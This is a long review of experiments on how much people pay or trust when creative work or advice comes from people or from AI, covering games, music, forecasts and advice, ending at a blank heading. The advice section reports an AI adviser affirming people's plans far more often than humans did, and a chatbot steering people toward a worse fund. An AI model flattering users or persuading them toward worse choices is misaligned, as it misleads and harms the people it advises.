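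An AI label would probably lower the price more for the works that the filter discards. Suppose again that the premium a buyer pays for an unlabelled work is proportional to how likely she thinks it is that a person made it. An AI label then lowers her price by that probability times the full premium. If the full premium is 70p, the label takes 35p off a picture that she thinks is equally likely to be human or AI work. Readers of Astral Codex Ten judged their own favourite pictures human 77% of the time, and at that probability the label would take off about 54p.

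## A market for computer games made by people and by AI

Conlon and Schwardmann did not filter their games in this way, so buyers were offered whatever a person or an AI had produced, good or bad. The two economists wanted to test two reasons why people might keep a role in creative work as AI improves. People may have better taste than an AI, and so design better products even when machines do the routine work, which would show up in the blind gap. Buyers may also want a person to have been involved in making what they buy, which would show up in the human premium.

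They ran three studies between July and early September 2026, with 1,025 people from the recruitment website Prolific and more than 1,600 games.

### How people and the AI made the games

In Study 1, 296 people each designed up to three games, then acted as customers for someone else's. Each game started from a "basic game", one of seven plain black-and-white versions of familiar types, such as falling blocks or a paddle and ball. Designers typed instructions to a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software on request, so designers didn't need to know how to program and only had to contribute their ideas and their sense of what was fun. They had to play each new version for at least ten seconds before asking for more changes, and the game was finished after three rounds. Another participant would then price the game, and the designer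 would earn that price as a bonus, up to $1.

When the AI worked alone, a second Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, received the basic game's code and a request to make the game more creative, engaging and fun. It replied with one short paragraph, which the same coding agent turned into a game with no later rounds of changes. Two-thirds of the designers watched this happen, after either their first or their second game.

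Study 2 repeated the design phase with 180 professionals (game developers, graphic designers, content creators and other employees of the games industry). Study 3 recruited 549 new customers who had not designed any games. Each customer priced four games from a pool that contained 503 games made by the professionals, 388 by the amateurs and 297 by the AI alone.

Conlon (2026), in *Production with and by AI*, registered the first study in June, added the professionals on 4 August and the new customers on 29 August. The researchers therefore planned Study 3 after collecting the data from Study 1, but before anyone in Study 3 had named a price. They left blank the field on the registration form for the smallest effect the design could reliably detect.

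### The AI's lead

Under the random-price method, each buyer named a price, from $0 to $1, to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the basic game it came from. In Study 1, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In Study 3, they also offered more for the AI's games than for the professionals', by 0.16 SD. The professionals' games averaged 35 cents, slightly less than the amateurs' games in Study 1, but different buyers set the two figures, so they don't show that professionals did worse.

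Buyers in Study 3 rated every game for fun, creativity, polish and clarity, and they offered 15.4 cents more for a game they rated one standard deviation higher on an index of all four. This figure comes from comparing each buyer's own offers, while Abel and Johnson's equivalent for a short story, 4.8 cents, comes from comparing different readers. Buyers were paying attention to what they bought, so careless pricing can't explain why they ignored the labels.

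A person with an AI did worse than an AI alone. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for short written answers to three open-ended tasks, where pairs of AI agents beat a single AI and pairs of people came last. It cites earlier work in which people who collaborated with an AI gained little because they deferred to it or did too little to refine the shared ideas.

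Some evidence suggests that the designers were short of ideas. After the designers watched the AI at work, buyers rated their later games higher for fun (by 0.21 SD), creativity (0.26) and polish (0.25), though not for clarity. Prices rose by 0.11 SD, which could easily be chance.

### What the labels changed

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned some buyers to a blind arm and told them only that each game came from another participant's survey. The other buyers read, both before pricing each game and while playing it, either that another participant had designed it with an AI or that an AI had designed it alone.

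The table gives the average offers in Study 1. The first two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the overall averages, assuming half the buyers were in each arm.

| | People working with AI | AI alone | Human minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers not told | 39 cents | 51 cents | −11.8 cents |
| Buyers told | 35 cents | 43 cents | −7.5 cents |

Once buyers knew who had made the games, they offered 7.5 cents less for the human-made ones and 11.8 cents less for the AI-made ones. The estimated human premium is the difference, 4.3 cents, which is more than a third of the AI games' lead before disclosure. But the standard error is 4.4 cents, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to +13 cents.

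Adding Study 3 makes the estimate more precise and moves it close to zero. Across both studies and all the human designers, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know the origin and 6.0 cents when they did:

human premium = −6.0 − (−6.8) = 0.8 cents

Conlon and Schwardmann report a p-value of 0.79 for this difference but no interval. The interval can be recovered from the p-value. A p-value of 0.79 means that the estimate is about 0.27 standard errors from zero, which gives

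standard error ≈ 0.8 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 3.0 cents

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.8 ± 1.96 × 3.0 ≈ −5 to +7 cents

The studies therefore found no sign of a human premium in this market, but they could have missed one of 7 cents, which is almost a fifth of the price of a typical human game and as large as the AI's lead. With this standard error, a premium had to be at least 8.4 cents for the studies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a premium of 2 cents as reliably would have required about eighteen times as many buyers.

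Buyers who knew the origin still offered significantly more for the AI's games, so labeling seems unlikely to have erased the human designers' disadvantage. If the true premium is near the top of the interval, the AI's lead must be larger than the studies estimated when buyers didn't know the origin and smaller when they did, say 10 cents and 3 cents. Even then, a seller who cared only about revenue would have stocked the AI's games.

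### Whether buyers could tell, and whether they noticed

As with any crossed design, the subtraction would give the wrong result if blind buyers could recognise the AI's games. In Study 3 the researchers told blind buyers that the pool contained both kinds, then asked how likely it was that a person had designed each game. The payment rule gave buyers a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a buyer answers 60% and a computer then draws a number between 0 and 100. If the number is below 60, she wins a prize if a person designed the game. If it is 75, she has a 75% chance of winning the prize whoever designed the game. If her answer is too high, she can end up betting on the game when the draw would have given her better odds. If it is too low, she can end up with the draw's odds when the game was the better bet.

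Buyers could not tell the games made by people from those made by AI, so the 0.8 cents is close to the full premium under the formula that corrects for blind buyers' guesses.

Buyers also noticed the labels. When asked right after naming a price whether the game's label had said human or AI, they answered correctly 92.8% of the time. People may remember a label without believing it, and many readers in the newsletter experiment thought a real news photograph was AI-made even when it carried the agency's credit. But the buyers in Study 1 had just designed games with the same coding agent, so they had little reason to doubt that other people had done so too.

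Players' guesses about who made a game do correlate with how much they enjoy it. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Playing the Imitation Game*, had 142 Americans play levels of Super Mario Bros. and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, typically for under a minute each. Players correctly guessed whether a human or AI had made a level 53% of the time, not significantly better than chance. They rated levels they believed were human-made 3.72 out of 5 for fun, and levels they believed were AI-made 2.92. Ratings did not differ significantly by who had actually made the level.

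That gap in fun is about 0.63 SD. In the games market, an extra SD of fun was worth 14.9 cents, so if believing a human designed a game made it that much more fun, labels should have produced a premium of about 9 cents. The upper end of the interval is below that. It seems more likely that players enjoy a level first and then assume a person made it, as readers of Astral Codex Ten did with their favourite pictures. The comparison is loose, though, because the human label in the games market also mentioned AI.

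### Paying the person who made it

Some buyers might pay extra because the money reaches a person. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann split the labelled buyers in Study 3 into two arms of about 180 people each. In one, buyers read that the designer of a human game would receive whatever price they named. In the other, they read that their price would not affect the designer's bonus, because another customer's price had already set it. Both statements were true. Buyers did not offer more when their price went to the designer.

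Buyers in the first arm could also be generous at little cost, because the designer received the price that the buyer named, while the buyer paid at most the price on the spinner. If a buyer who values a game at 30 cents names 50 cents to help the designer, she loses 2 cents on average under the random-price method, and the designer gains 20 cents. A buyer with even a slight wish to support the maker should have named a higher price if she worked this out, but many people probably didn't.

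This result differs from the wall art experiment for *Generative AI and Artists*, in which people were more willing to buy when the artist received a percentage of each sale. Those purchases were hypothetical, and a share of a picture's sale is closer to how people think about supporting artists than a bonus for a stranger who spent a few minutes on a website.

### What the designers expected

Designers forecast the price that their own customer would name, and earned 10 cents for a forecast within 2 cents of it.

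| | Forecast | Actual offer | Games forecast to get nothing | Games that got nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 52 cents | 37 cents | 3.0% | 16.5% |
| Professionals | 55 cents | 35 cents | 3.6% | 20.0% |

The professionals' predictions were less accurate than the amateurs'. Both groups also expected their games to sell for more than the AI's, and changed their minds only after seeing the AI design a game. The researchers worry that workers who don't foresee being replaced have little reason to retrain in advance.

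About 73% of amateurs and 71% of professionals said they enjoyed designing a game a lot or loved it. Amateurs would have paid 41 cents on average to design one rather than skip it, though that sum includes the bonus they hoped to earn. Watching the AI seems to have lowered designers' pride in their games by 0.14 SD and the price they would pay to put a game on a public website by 0.13 SD. Both results are borderline significant and come from a set of twelve outcomes, so they could be due to chance. If the declines are real, economic statistics would miss them, since GDP counts the games and the wages but not the satisfaction of making the games.

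### Did the design favour people?

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that several features of their market should have helped the human designers. They limited the AI to one paragraph, while people had three rounds of changes. The customers in Study 1 were designers themselves, so they were likely to sympathise with other designers. The labels also made the AI's part in each game very clear.

The first of these reasons makes the AI's lead in quality more impressive, but it has no bearing on the premium, because the subtraction removes differences in quality. The second and third are relevant to the premium, as is the mixture of labels, which the researchers don't list among their reasons. A quarter of the games in Study 3 came from the AI alone, so about two in three buyers who were shown labels would have seen both kinds among their four games. Neef and colleagues found a larger gap between human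 and AI pictures when people saw both labels.

The estimates fit the idea that fellow designers are more sympathetic. The premium was 4.3 cents in Study 1, and the pooled figure of 0.8 cents implies that it was around zero or slightly negative in Study 3, whose buyers had designed nothing. But chance could easily produce a difference this large between the studies.

### Games that people made with AI

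The biggest limitation of this market is that nobody in it sold a game made without AI. Opus 4.8 wrote the code for every game, and the label that counted as human said that the participant had worked with an AI. So the premium of 0.8 cents is what buyers paid for a person to direct the AI. For creative writing, Raj and colleagues found that crediting a person who wrote with AI lowered a story's appeal as much as crediting the AI alone. If game buyers think the same way, the premium would be close to zero even if they would pay well for a game that a person had coded by hand.

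However, games made without AI are becoming rare. Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*, reports the platform's figures for October 2026, which rank games by hours played. A customer choosing among games like these is realistically choosing between more and less human direction, which is what the experiment tested.

Players say they dislike AI in games. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) describes PC gamers as stubbornly hostile to it. In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) found that reviewers on the games shop Steam were less likely to recommend games that disclose generative AI than games with procedurally generated content, although the two groups of games differ in many ways besides AI. The people who write those reviews are a different group from Prolific participants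 who play a stranger's game for a minute, and a small group of committed customers can matter more to a studio than the average buyer.

A minute is also a short time to judge a designer's taste. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Pre-Obsoleted Report 1* (2026) describes six months of building fuller games with AI agents. The agents' games could pass every item on a checklist and still not be fun, so the team had a human playtester grade each phase. The team concluded that knowing what to build and what makes a game enjoyable was still hard to automate, but that the limits of automation were shifting. The AI's lead might therefore shrink or reverse in games that have to hold a player's interest for hours. That would change the blind gap but wouldn't show what buyers would pay for the label.

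Buyers could offer only between $0 and $1, which may have hidden some strong preferences. A buyer who would have wanted compensation for playing an AI's game could only offer zero, the same as someone who found it no better than the basic game. A buyer who valued a game at more than $1 could not offer more than that.

The designers were also anonymous, and buyers paid only to play a game, so they couldn't display it, give it to a friend or own the only copy. Most theories that predict a lasting premium depend on a known maker or this kind of ownership. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that other approaches, such as letting buyers get to know the person they are buying from, might bring out a preference for human work better than a label does. They expect their results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about markets where a few stars take much of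 the money, such as music and books, whose buyers often know the maker's name before the work.

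## Music: liking, listening and payment

Conlon and Schwardmann were unsure whether their result for games would apply to music, and the most similar music experiment suggests that it does not. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, found that listeners valued AI songs as highly as human ones until they learned that AI had made them, after which they were willing to pay less. Other music experiments have mixed results on whether a label matters at all, and most measured enjoyment or imagined behavior rather than real payments.

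### Three German-language studies

| Study | People | Dates | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2018 and 2021 | Nothing (a survey of attitudes) | No clear rejection of AI music |
| 2 | 425 | 2024 | Whether AI music carried an AI label | No penalty for the label |
| 3 | 1,248 | 2024 | Whether a human or AI made the song, and whether listeners knew | Listeners valued AI songs less once they knew |

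Most people in Study 1 had probably never knowingly heard a song by an AI, so it was easy for them to be tolerant. Attitudes have probably become more negative since. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), the research firm Luminate found that net interest in AI-made music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025.

In Study 2, people rated playlists and single songs of electronic dance music, some with vocals and some without. The AI label did not lower ratings with or without vocals, so a synthetic singing voice doesn't seem to put people off. But the study was fairly small. If half of the 425 people saw the label and each gave one rating, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.17 SD, the size that Bellaiche and colleagues found for liking pictures.

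Study 3 used the crossed design with regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. Participants rated how likely they were to listen to a song again and how much they would pay to hear it. Those who did not know the songs' origin were slightly more likely to want to hear the AI songs again, but would pay about the same for AI and human songs. Telling listeners the origin lowered both measures for AI songs.

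Neither the paper's abstract nor the researchers' summary for ProMarket gives the average price in each of the four conditions or the gaps by genre. Neither makes clear whether anyone actually had to pay, so it is safer to treat the prices as hypothetical.

The blind gap in price was about zero, so the human premium is roughly equal to the disclosed gap. Its size depends on how disclosure changed the price of human songs, which is not in the summary. Suppose blind listeners would pay 50 cents for either kind, and disclosure cuts the price of AI songs to 44 cents. The premium is 6 cents if human songs stay at 50 cents and zero if they also fall to 44. Both prices could fall, as offers for both kinds of game did after disclosure in Conlon and Schwardmann's first study. But the human label in that study mentioned AI, and a label that simply credits a person gives listeners less reason to pay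 less, so a positive premium is more likely. Subtracting the blind gap from the disclosed gap should also capture nearly all of the premium, since listeners generally could not tell the two kinds of song apart.

### Pop against electronic music

Friedrichsen and colleagues report that pop listeners account for most of the effect. This is weaker evidence of a difference between genres than it seems. If each listener priced one song and the genres had equal numbers, the study could detect these premiums four times in five:

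| Comparison | Standard error | Premium or difference it would detect |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,248 listeners | 0.11 SD | 0.32 SD |
| One genre (624 listeners) | 0.16 SD | 0.45 SD |
| Pop premium minus electronic premium | 0.23 SD | 0.63 SD |

With these numbers, the premium could easily be statistically significant for pop but not for electronic music, even if it were the same size for both. Having each listener price several songs would make the estimates more precise.

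Earlier work gives some reason to think the difference is real. Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Composer Bias*, found that an AI label lowered liking for classical music but not for electronic music. Listeners were also more likely to guess that an AI had composed the electronic pieces. The researchers' explanation was that electronic music already sounds like AI, while classical music sounds human.

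This would explain why the label made no difference in Friedrichsen's Study 2, where the unlabelled group may already have suspected software, so the label would have added little information. It explains less when one group sees a human label and the other an AI label, because listeners who believe their labels end up with opposite beliefs whatever they first assumed. In that case, fans of electronic music may not mind a machine composer because they already enjoy sounds that people make with machines. If so, the premium should be largest in genres where listeners follow a particular singer or songwriter, and experiments with anonymous songs would understate it there.

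### Stories that listeners imagine

A song can lose some of its value to listeners even if they don't rate it much lower. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music*, Wu and Holmes (2026) studied whether people imagine a story while they listen to instrumental music, which psychologists call narrative listening.

In their first study, 99 American adults heard six one-minute pieces by composers such as Mozart, Debussy and Schoenberg, all played by software. Participants knew that either a human or a computer had composed each piece, but not which. They were more likely to imagine a story when they believed that a person had composed the music. The causation could run either way, since a vivid story might convince a listener that a person composed the piece. Readers of Astral Codex Ten similarly tended to judge their favourite pictures human, and *Exploring listeners' perceptions of AI-generated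 and human-composed music for functional emotional applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025) found that most people who preferred an AI track thought a human had made it.

The second study randomly assigned the labels. Three hundred new participants each heard eight piano pieces, four by human composers and four that the music program AIVA had modelled on them. The label "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" stayed on the screen while each piece played, and half the labels were false. The last two rows of the table come from the paper's supplement, *AI-Composed Music & Imagined Narratives*.

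| What listeners reported | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a story | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Engagement with the story (1 to 6) | 3.42 | 3.23 | 0.17 SD |
| How enjoyable, moving and so on the piece was (1 to 6) | 3.66 | 3.50 | 0.14 SD |
| Felt the music was trying to express something (1 to 6) | 4.14 | 3.78 | 0.27 SD |

The label had these effects regardless of who had actually composed the piece. The effects were about as large as the AI label's effect on liking for pictures. The largest was on whether the music seemed to express anything, which fits the idea that listeners want contact with a composer's mind.

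Wu and Holmes conclude that people imagined fewer stories and less engaging ones, but it is uncertain whether the stories were less engaging. Everyone answered the engagement questions, including one about how vivid the imagined story was, even if they had said they imagined none. If people with a story averaged 4.6 on engagement and people without one averaged 1.9, the drop in the share who imagined a story, from 57% to 50%, would account for the whole fall in engagement, even if the stories were equally engaging under either label.

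Wu and Holmes had earlier run two experiments with short descriptions of how a person or an AI had composed each piece. The results were all in the same direction, but most were not significant. In the larger experiment, with 298 people, 61% imagined a story for the pieces credited to people and 59% for those credited to AI. Each person heard only four pieces, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. A description may also give listeners something to imagine, whoever the composer is.

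None of these experiments measured payment or listening time, and the software performances had no human player. A listener who pays for a recording by a favourite pianist may care much more about who is playing than about what she imagines while listening.

### Songs that gained from an AI label

*An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study by Suqi Chia, Andree Hartanto and Eddie Tong that found no penalty for songs labeled as AI-made. They used Suno, a program that generates complete songs, to make eight pop songs from the prompt "pop genre, happy and chill". Sixty-four university students in Singapore heard a 30-second excerpt from the chorus of each. The researchers randomly credited four songs to a human and four to an AI, with invented names such as Victoria Moore and TuneSoft.

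The students reported stronger positive emotions, such as happiness and awe, for the songs with an AI label. The label did not significantly change how much they wanted to hear a song again, how likely they were to buy it, or whether it created pictures in their minds. The last result, which comes closest to testing Wu and Holmes's finding, does not support it.

| | Friedrichsen's Study 3 | Wu and Holmes's second study | Chia's study |
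|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 1,248 German-speaking fans of pop or electronic music | 300 American adults | 64 students in Singapore |
| Music | Pop and electronic songs by people and by AI | Piano pieces by people and by AI | Pop excerpts, all by AI |
| Comparison | Origin disclosed or not | Human label or AI label | Human label or AI label, with an invented name |
| Effect of disclosing AI | Less wish to replay, lower price | Fewer imagined stories, weaker impressions | More positive emotion, no drop in wish to replay or buy |

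Sample size accounts for part of the disagreement. Chia's team, like Wu and Holmes, played each person eight pieces, four under each label. If the label had lowered the students' answers as much as it lowered engagement for Wu and Holmes, a study with 64 people would have found a significant drop only a little more than half the time. Chia's team also excluded 26 of its original 90 students, some for inattention and some because they had guessed the study's purpose. Those who guessed it was about AI labels may have been the ones who cared most about them.

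The AI label may have raised the students' emotions because they were pleasantly surprised, even awed, to learn that a program made a catchy chorus. The small sample does not explain the increase, but the students answered many kinds of question, so one significant result could also be luck.

Genre cannot be the whole explanation, because Chia's songs were pop, the genre that seemed to produce the penalty in Germany. The kind of pop song may matter more. A cheerful chorus made to a mood prompt reveals little about its writer, so crediting a human adds little. A full song about a break-up might lose more of its value if the singer had never been through one.

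Seeing both labels also produced no penalty among the students, although Neef and colleagues found that it widened the gap for pictures. The wording may have worked against a penalty, because Victoria Moore was an unknown name and the students had no reason to expect more from her than from TuneSoft.

### Enjoying a song and playing it again

The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe, in which 88% of people said they preferred human-made music in the abstract. After hearing up to 60 seconds of an AI-generated song, people rated it as highly when it was labelled AI-made as when it was labelled human-made. But they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music, which included replaying it, exploring the artist's other work and sharing it.

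We would expect the first part if people use the label to guess at quality and no longer need it once they have heard the music. Poetry was different, and Raj and colleagues also found that readers marked down AI-labelled poems even after reading them. Listeners can tell within seconds whether they like a tune, but a poem leaves more room for doubt about what its author meant.

The reluctance to endorse needs another explanation. Poe thinks that people like the songs but do not want others to know. If so, the label should reduce sharing but have little effect on what people play alone. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that people were less keen to replay labelled songs even when nobody else was involved, so embarrassment is unlikely to be the only reason.

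Replay is arguably a better measure of value than enjoyment, because people replay only what they prefer to anything else they could hear. But Friedrichsen's and Chia's teams asked people how likely they were to listen again and did not count how often they did. A listener who disapproves of AI may sincerely say that she won't return to a song, then leave it in her playlist because she has forgotten that AI made it.

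### From one song to a monthly fee

Few people now buy songs one at a time. Streaming services collected $20.4 billion in 2024, 69% of the world's recorded-music revenue, according to ProMarket. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, and the services pass about 70% of their revenue to artists and record labels in proportion to how often people play their songs.

The price someone puts on one song is a poor guide to what she will do as a subscriber. If she values a human song at 50 cents and an AI song at 44 cents, she can play either at no extra cost, so the 6-cent difference affects only which she plays first. When she is choosing between two songs she likes equally, a premium of a penny is enough to make her pick the human one every time. But if the service picks the next song while she cooks dinner, she may never see the label, and then even a 20-cent premium would change nothing.

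What artists earn depends on their share of plays:

artist's income = royalty pool × plays of the artist's songs ÷ all plays

If AI songs had 20% of plays and an AI label cut those plays by a fifth, with listeners switching to human songs, the AI share would fall to 16% and human artists would earn 5% more from the same royalty pool. But Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, puts AI songs currently at under 0.5% of listening, so even if labels stopped people playing them altogether, human artists' income would rise by only about half a per cent.

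Friedrichsen and colleagues warn that the pool itself may also shrink if subscribers find mostly AI music, labelled as such, and think the service is worth less. Whether that happens depends on how people value the whole catalogue, which still contains all the human songs when AI songs are added. A subscriber could put a much lower price on AI songs than on human ones and still pay the same fee, because she never plays the AI songs.

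The closest evidence on fees is a survey for three Nordic organisations that collect royalties for songwriters and composers, and so have an interest in the result. Digi.no's *Mange vil betale for strømmetjeneste uten KI-musikk* reports that 22% of Norwegians said they would pay more for a streaming service without AI music, while over half would prefer one that offered only human music. So most people who want such a service apparently would not pay extra for it, even in a survey, where they did not actually have to pay. A service could still profit by selling an AI-free version to the 22%. If they all paid a fifth more and everyone else paid the usual fee, revenue would rise by about 4%.

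Labels on real services are also easier to miss than the ones in experiments. Wu and Holmes kept theirs in the middle of the screen for the whole piece. Apple Music and Spotify rely on record labels and distributors to declare the use of AI, and Spotify puts the information in a song's credits (Music Business Worldwide, *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*). The French service Deezer detects AI tracks and tags them itself. Even so, Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data show that 57% of people have some.

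## Advice and emotional support from a person or an AI

People usually have to pay for advice before they can judge it, whereas they can tell within seconds whether they like a song. Once they have heard a forecast or a diagnosis, they no longer need to buy it. They may also want more than the words. A patient asking about a rash wants the correct answer, and perhaps a doctor to hold accountable if it is wrong, while someone whose father has just died wants another person to care. Forecasts can eventually be checked, and diagnoses sometimes can, but there is no correct answer against which to check a letter of condolence.

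A buyer who has seen none of the advice has only her expectations to go on. In the formula for the premium, k is therefore zero, which leaves

premium for human advice = (expected value of human advice − expected value of AI advice) + h

Someone who would pay £10 more for a doctor's opinion than for an AI's may expect the doctor to be right more often. Or she may prefer a person's answer even if the AI's would be identical, and that preference is h.

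Accountability could contribute to both. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank and found that customers followed investment advice more often when it came from a human and an AI together than from an AI alone, particularly for risky investments. They also note that the investment company Vanguard offers clients human experts alongside its AI-based advice, while its competitor Wealthfront offers only automated advice. But people who want accountability may not need a human adviser, because a company could also promise to compensate clients for its AI's mistakes.

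### Stock forecasts for sale

In most experiments on advice, people receive it free. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) charged for it in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, which cites a review of 84 experiments where the advice was free. Between October 2023 and June 2024, 311 students at the University of Osaka saw charts of twelve months of share prices for unnamed American companies and forecast each price 30 days later. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error cost one point. This makes the advice easy to value, since advice that cuts someone's error by three percentage points is worth three points to her.

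The students then named the most they would pay, from 0 to 10 points, for a forecast of each chart, and the random-price method determined who bought. Some could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, others the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and the rest the average forecast of 233 earlier students. Each student knew only about the source they were offered.

| Averages in points, except the second row | Algorithm | Analysts | Other students |
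|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price they would pay | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
| How far buyers moved towards the advice | about 80% | about 80% | 57% |
| Gain in accuracy after buying | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Gain after subtracting the price paid | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |

The students would pay 0.76 points less for the analysts' forecasts than for the algorithm's. This negative human premium of about 0.3 SD was only marginally significant (p = 0.095). They cared more about expertise, and would pay 1.2 points more for the analysts' forecasts than for other students'. Both preferences cost them money. The algorithm was the least accurate of the three sources, and Hanaki and colleagues calculate that its forecasts would not have been worth buying at any price, while the analysts' would have been worth up to 1.9 points.

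In February 2026 they sold forecasts from the algorithm and the analysts to 201 new students. After each of twenty charts, every student saw how accurate the advice had been and how much it would have gained them, whether or not they had bought it. In the first round, students who read the same descriptions as before offered 3.03 points for the algorithm and 3.75 for the analysts, reversing the earlier order. With about 50 students in each group, the standard error of that gap is roughly half a point, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Together, the two experiments provide no evidence of a stable preference for either source.

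The feedback lowered prices by only 0.03 to 0.05 points a round. Students raised their offers for the algorithm when its advice had improved their forecasts, but gave less weight to whether the improvement had covered the cost. They kept overpaying, most of all for the algorithm. Share prices are an extreme case, because the success of any one forecast depends far more on luck than on its quality. People would probably learn faster about advice that is easier to judge, such as how to fix a boiler.

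### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than human forecasters. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, however, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which became known as algorithm appreciation. Experienced professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did.

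The Osaka students behaved a little like both groups. In the first experiment, before they had any feedback, they relied on the algorithm as much as on the analysts. In the second, they saw the errors after every chart and moved about 60% of the way towards the algorithm's forecasts and 71–77% of the way towards the analysts'. The algorithm's forecasts for the same charts were less accurate than the analysts', so relying on them less was sensible and need not indicate aversion.

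Results from other finance studies are mixed. Hanaki and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Önkal and others in which people relied less on identical stock forecasts when they believed an algorithm had produced them. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which Holzmeister and others asked clients to delegate their investment decisions. Clients were most willing to delegate to an algorithm, but those who delegated were willing to pay about the same for algorithms and human experts, so here too there was no premium for a person.

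People also follow AI advice when it is bad. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants read that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade moved choices significantly less.

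Influence of this kind may not extend to decisions without a correct answer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to make a binding decision about how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person.

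| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another participant | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Amount advisers suggested, when they named one | £36.70 | £35.90 | |
| Words the adviser wrote | 525 | 65 | |

People rated the AI's advice 0.89 SD higher in quality and the AI itself 0.92 SD more trustworthy, but donations did not differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the first two columns runs from about £8 less with the AI to £3 more, so a modest effect remains possible. Donations were similar partly because both kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same sum. The AI affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. If people gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them, the ratings are a poor guide to the value of the advice. Nobody had to pay for advice in this experiment, so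 it can't show whether people would have paid more for the advice they rated higher.

As with the GPT-4 story, people's ratings did not match their behaviour, but this time they rated the AI higher. The human advisers were ordinary participants who typed a few lines, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a person.

### The same medical advice, differently signed

Label-swap experiments keep the wording the same and change only the named source, and most of those on health find that people rate a text lower when it is attributed to AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two studies in which 2,280 people read scenarios about patients seeking medical advice. Everyone read the same advice, credited to an AI, a human physician, or a physician and an AI together. People found the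 advice less reliable and less empathetic under both labels that mentioned AI, and were less willing to follow it. Raj and colleagues found the same pattern for stories, which people rated no higher when they were credited to a person writing with AI than when they were credited to AI alone.

In a June 2026 survey experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people rated advice as more credible when they thought it came from a licensed nurse than from an AI. The source mattered less than whether the advice matched their intuitions. People are also less willing to see a doctor who uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description said they used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or did not mention AI. When the physician used AI for treatment, the competence rating fell from 3.85 to 3.58 (about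 0.3 SD), and willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15 (about 0.4 SD). Willingness to make an appointment is closer to a buying decision than a competence rating is, but nobody had to book one.

Results for more general advice are milder. Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, found that people rated AI advisers as less competent than human ones but did not rate their advice on societal and personal problems any lower. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, found that people said they were averse to personal advice from an AI, yet rated ChatGPT's advice above that of humans, though the gap narrowed when they knew its source.

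Identical words don't settle why a label matters, because a lay reader can't tell whether medical advice is correct even after reading it. Suppose a correct answer is worth £50 to her, and she thinks doctors are right 90% of the time and AI systems 70%. She would then pay £10 more for the same paragraph with a doctor's name on it:

(0.9 − 0.7) × £50 = £10

Her h is zero, and she pays the whole premium for the accuracy she expects. Swapping the label on a poem causes less of this problem, because a reader who has finished the poem has seen everything there is to judge.

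So the label swaps can show that the name on the advice matters, but not whether people want a human or just a correct answer. Participants in those studies also paid nothing. The Osaka experiments used real money, but students priced forecasts they had not seen, from sources that differed in quality. To measure h, researchers would have to tell buyers how accurate each source is, make sure they believe it, and then sell them the advice. The second Osaka experiment comes closest, since it showed students each source's record before most of their offers. They offered similar amounts for the algorithm's forecasts and the analysts', even though the algorithm's were worse, so there is no sign that they would pay extra for a human forecaster.

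### Comforting words from a program

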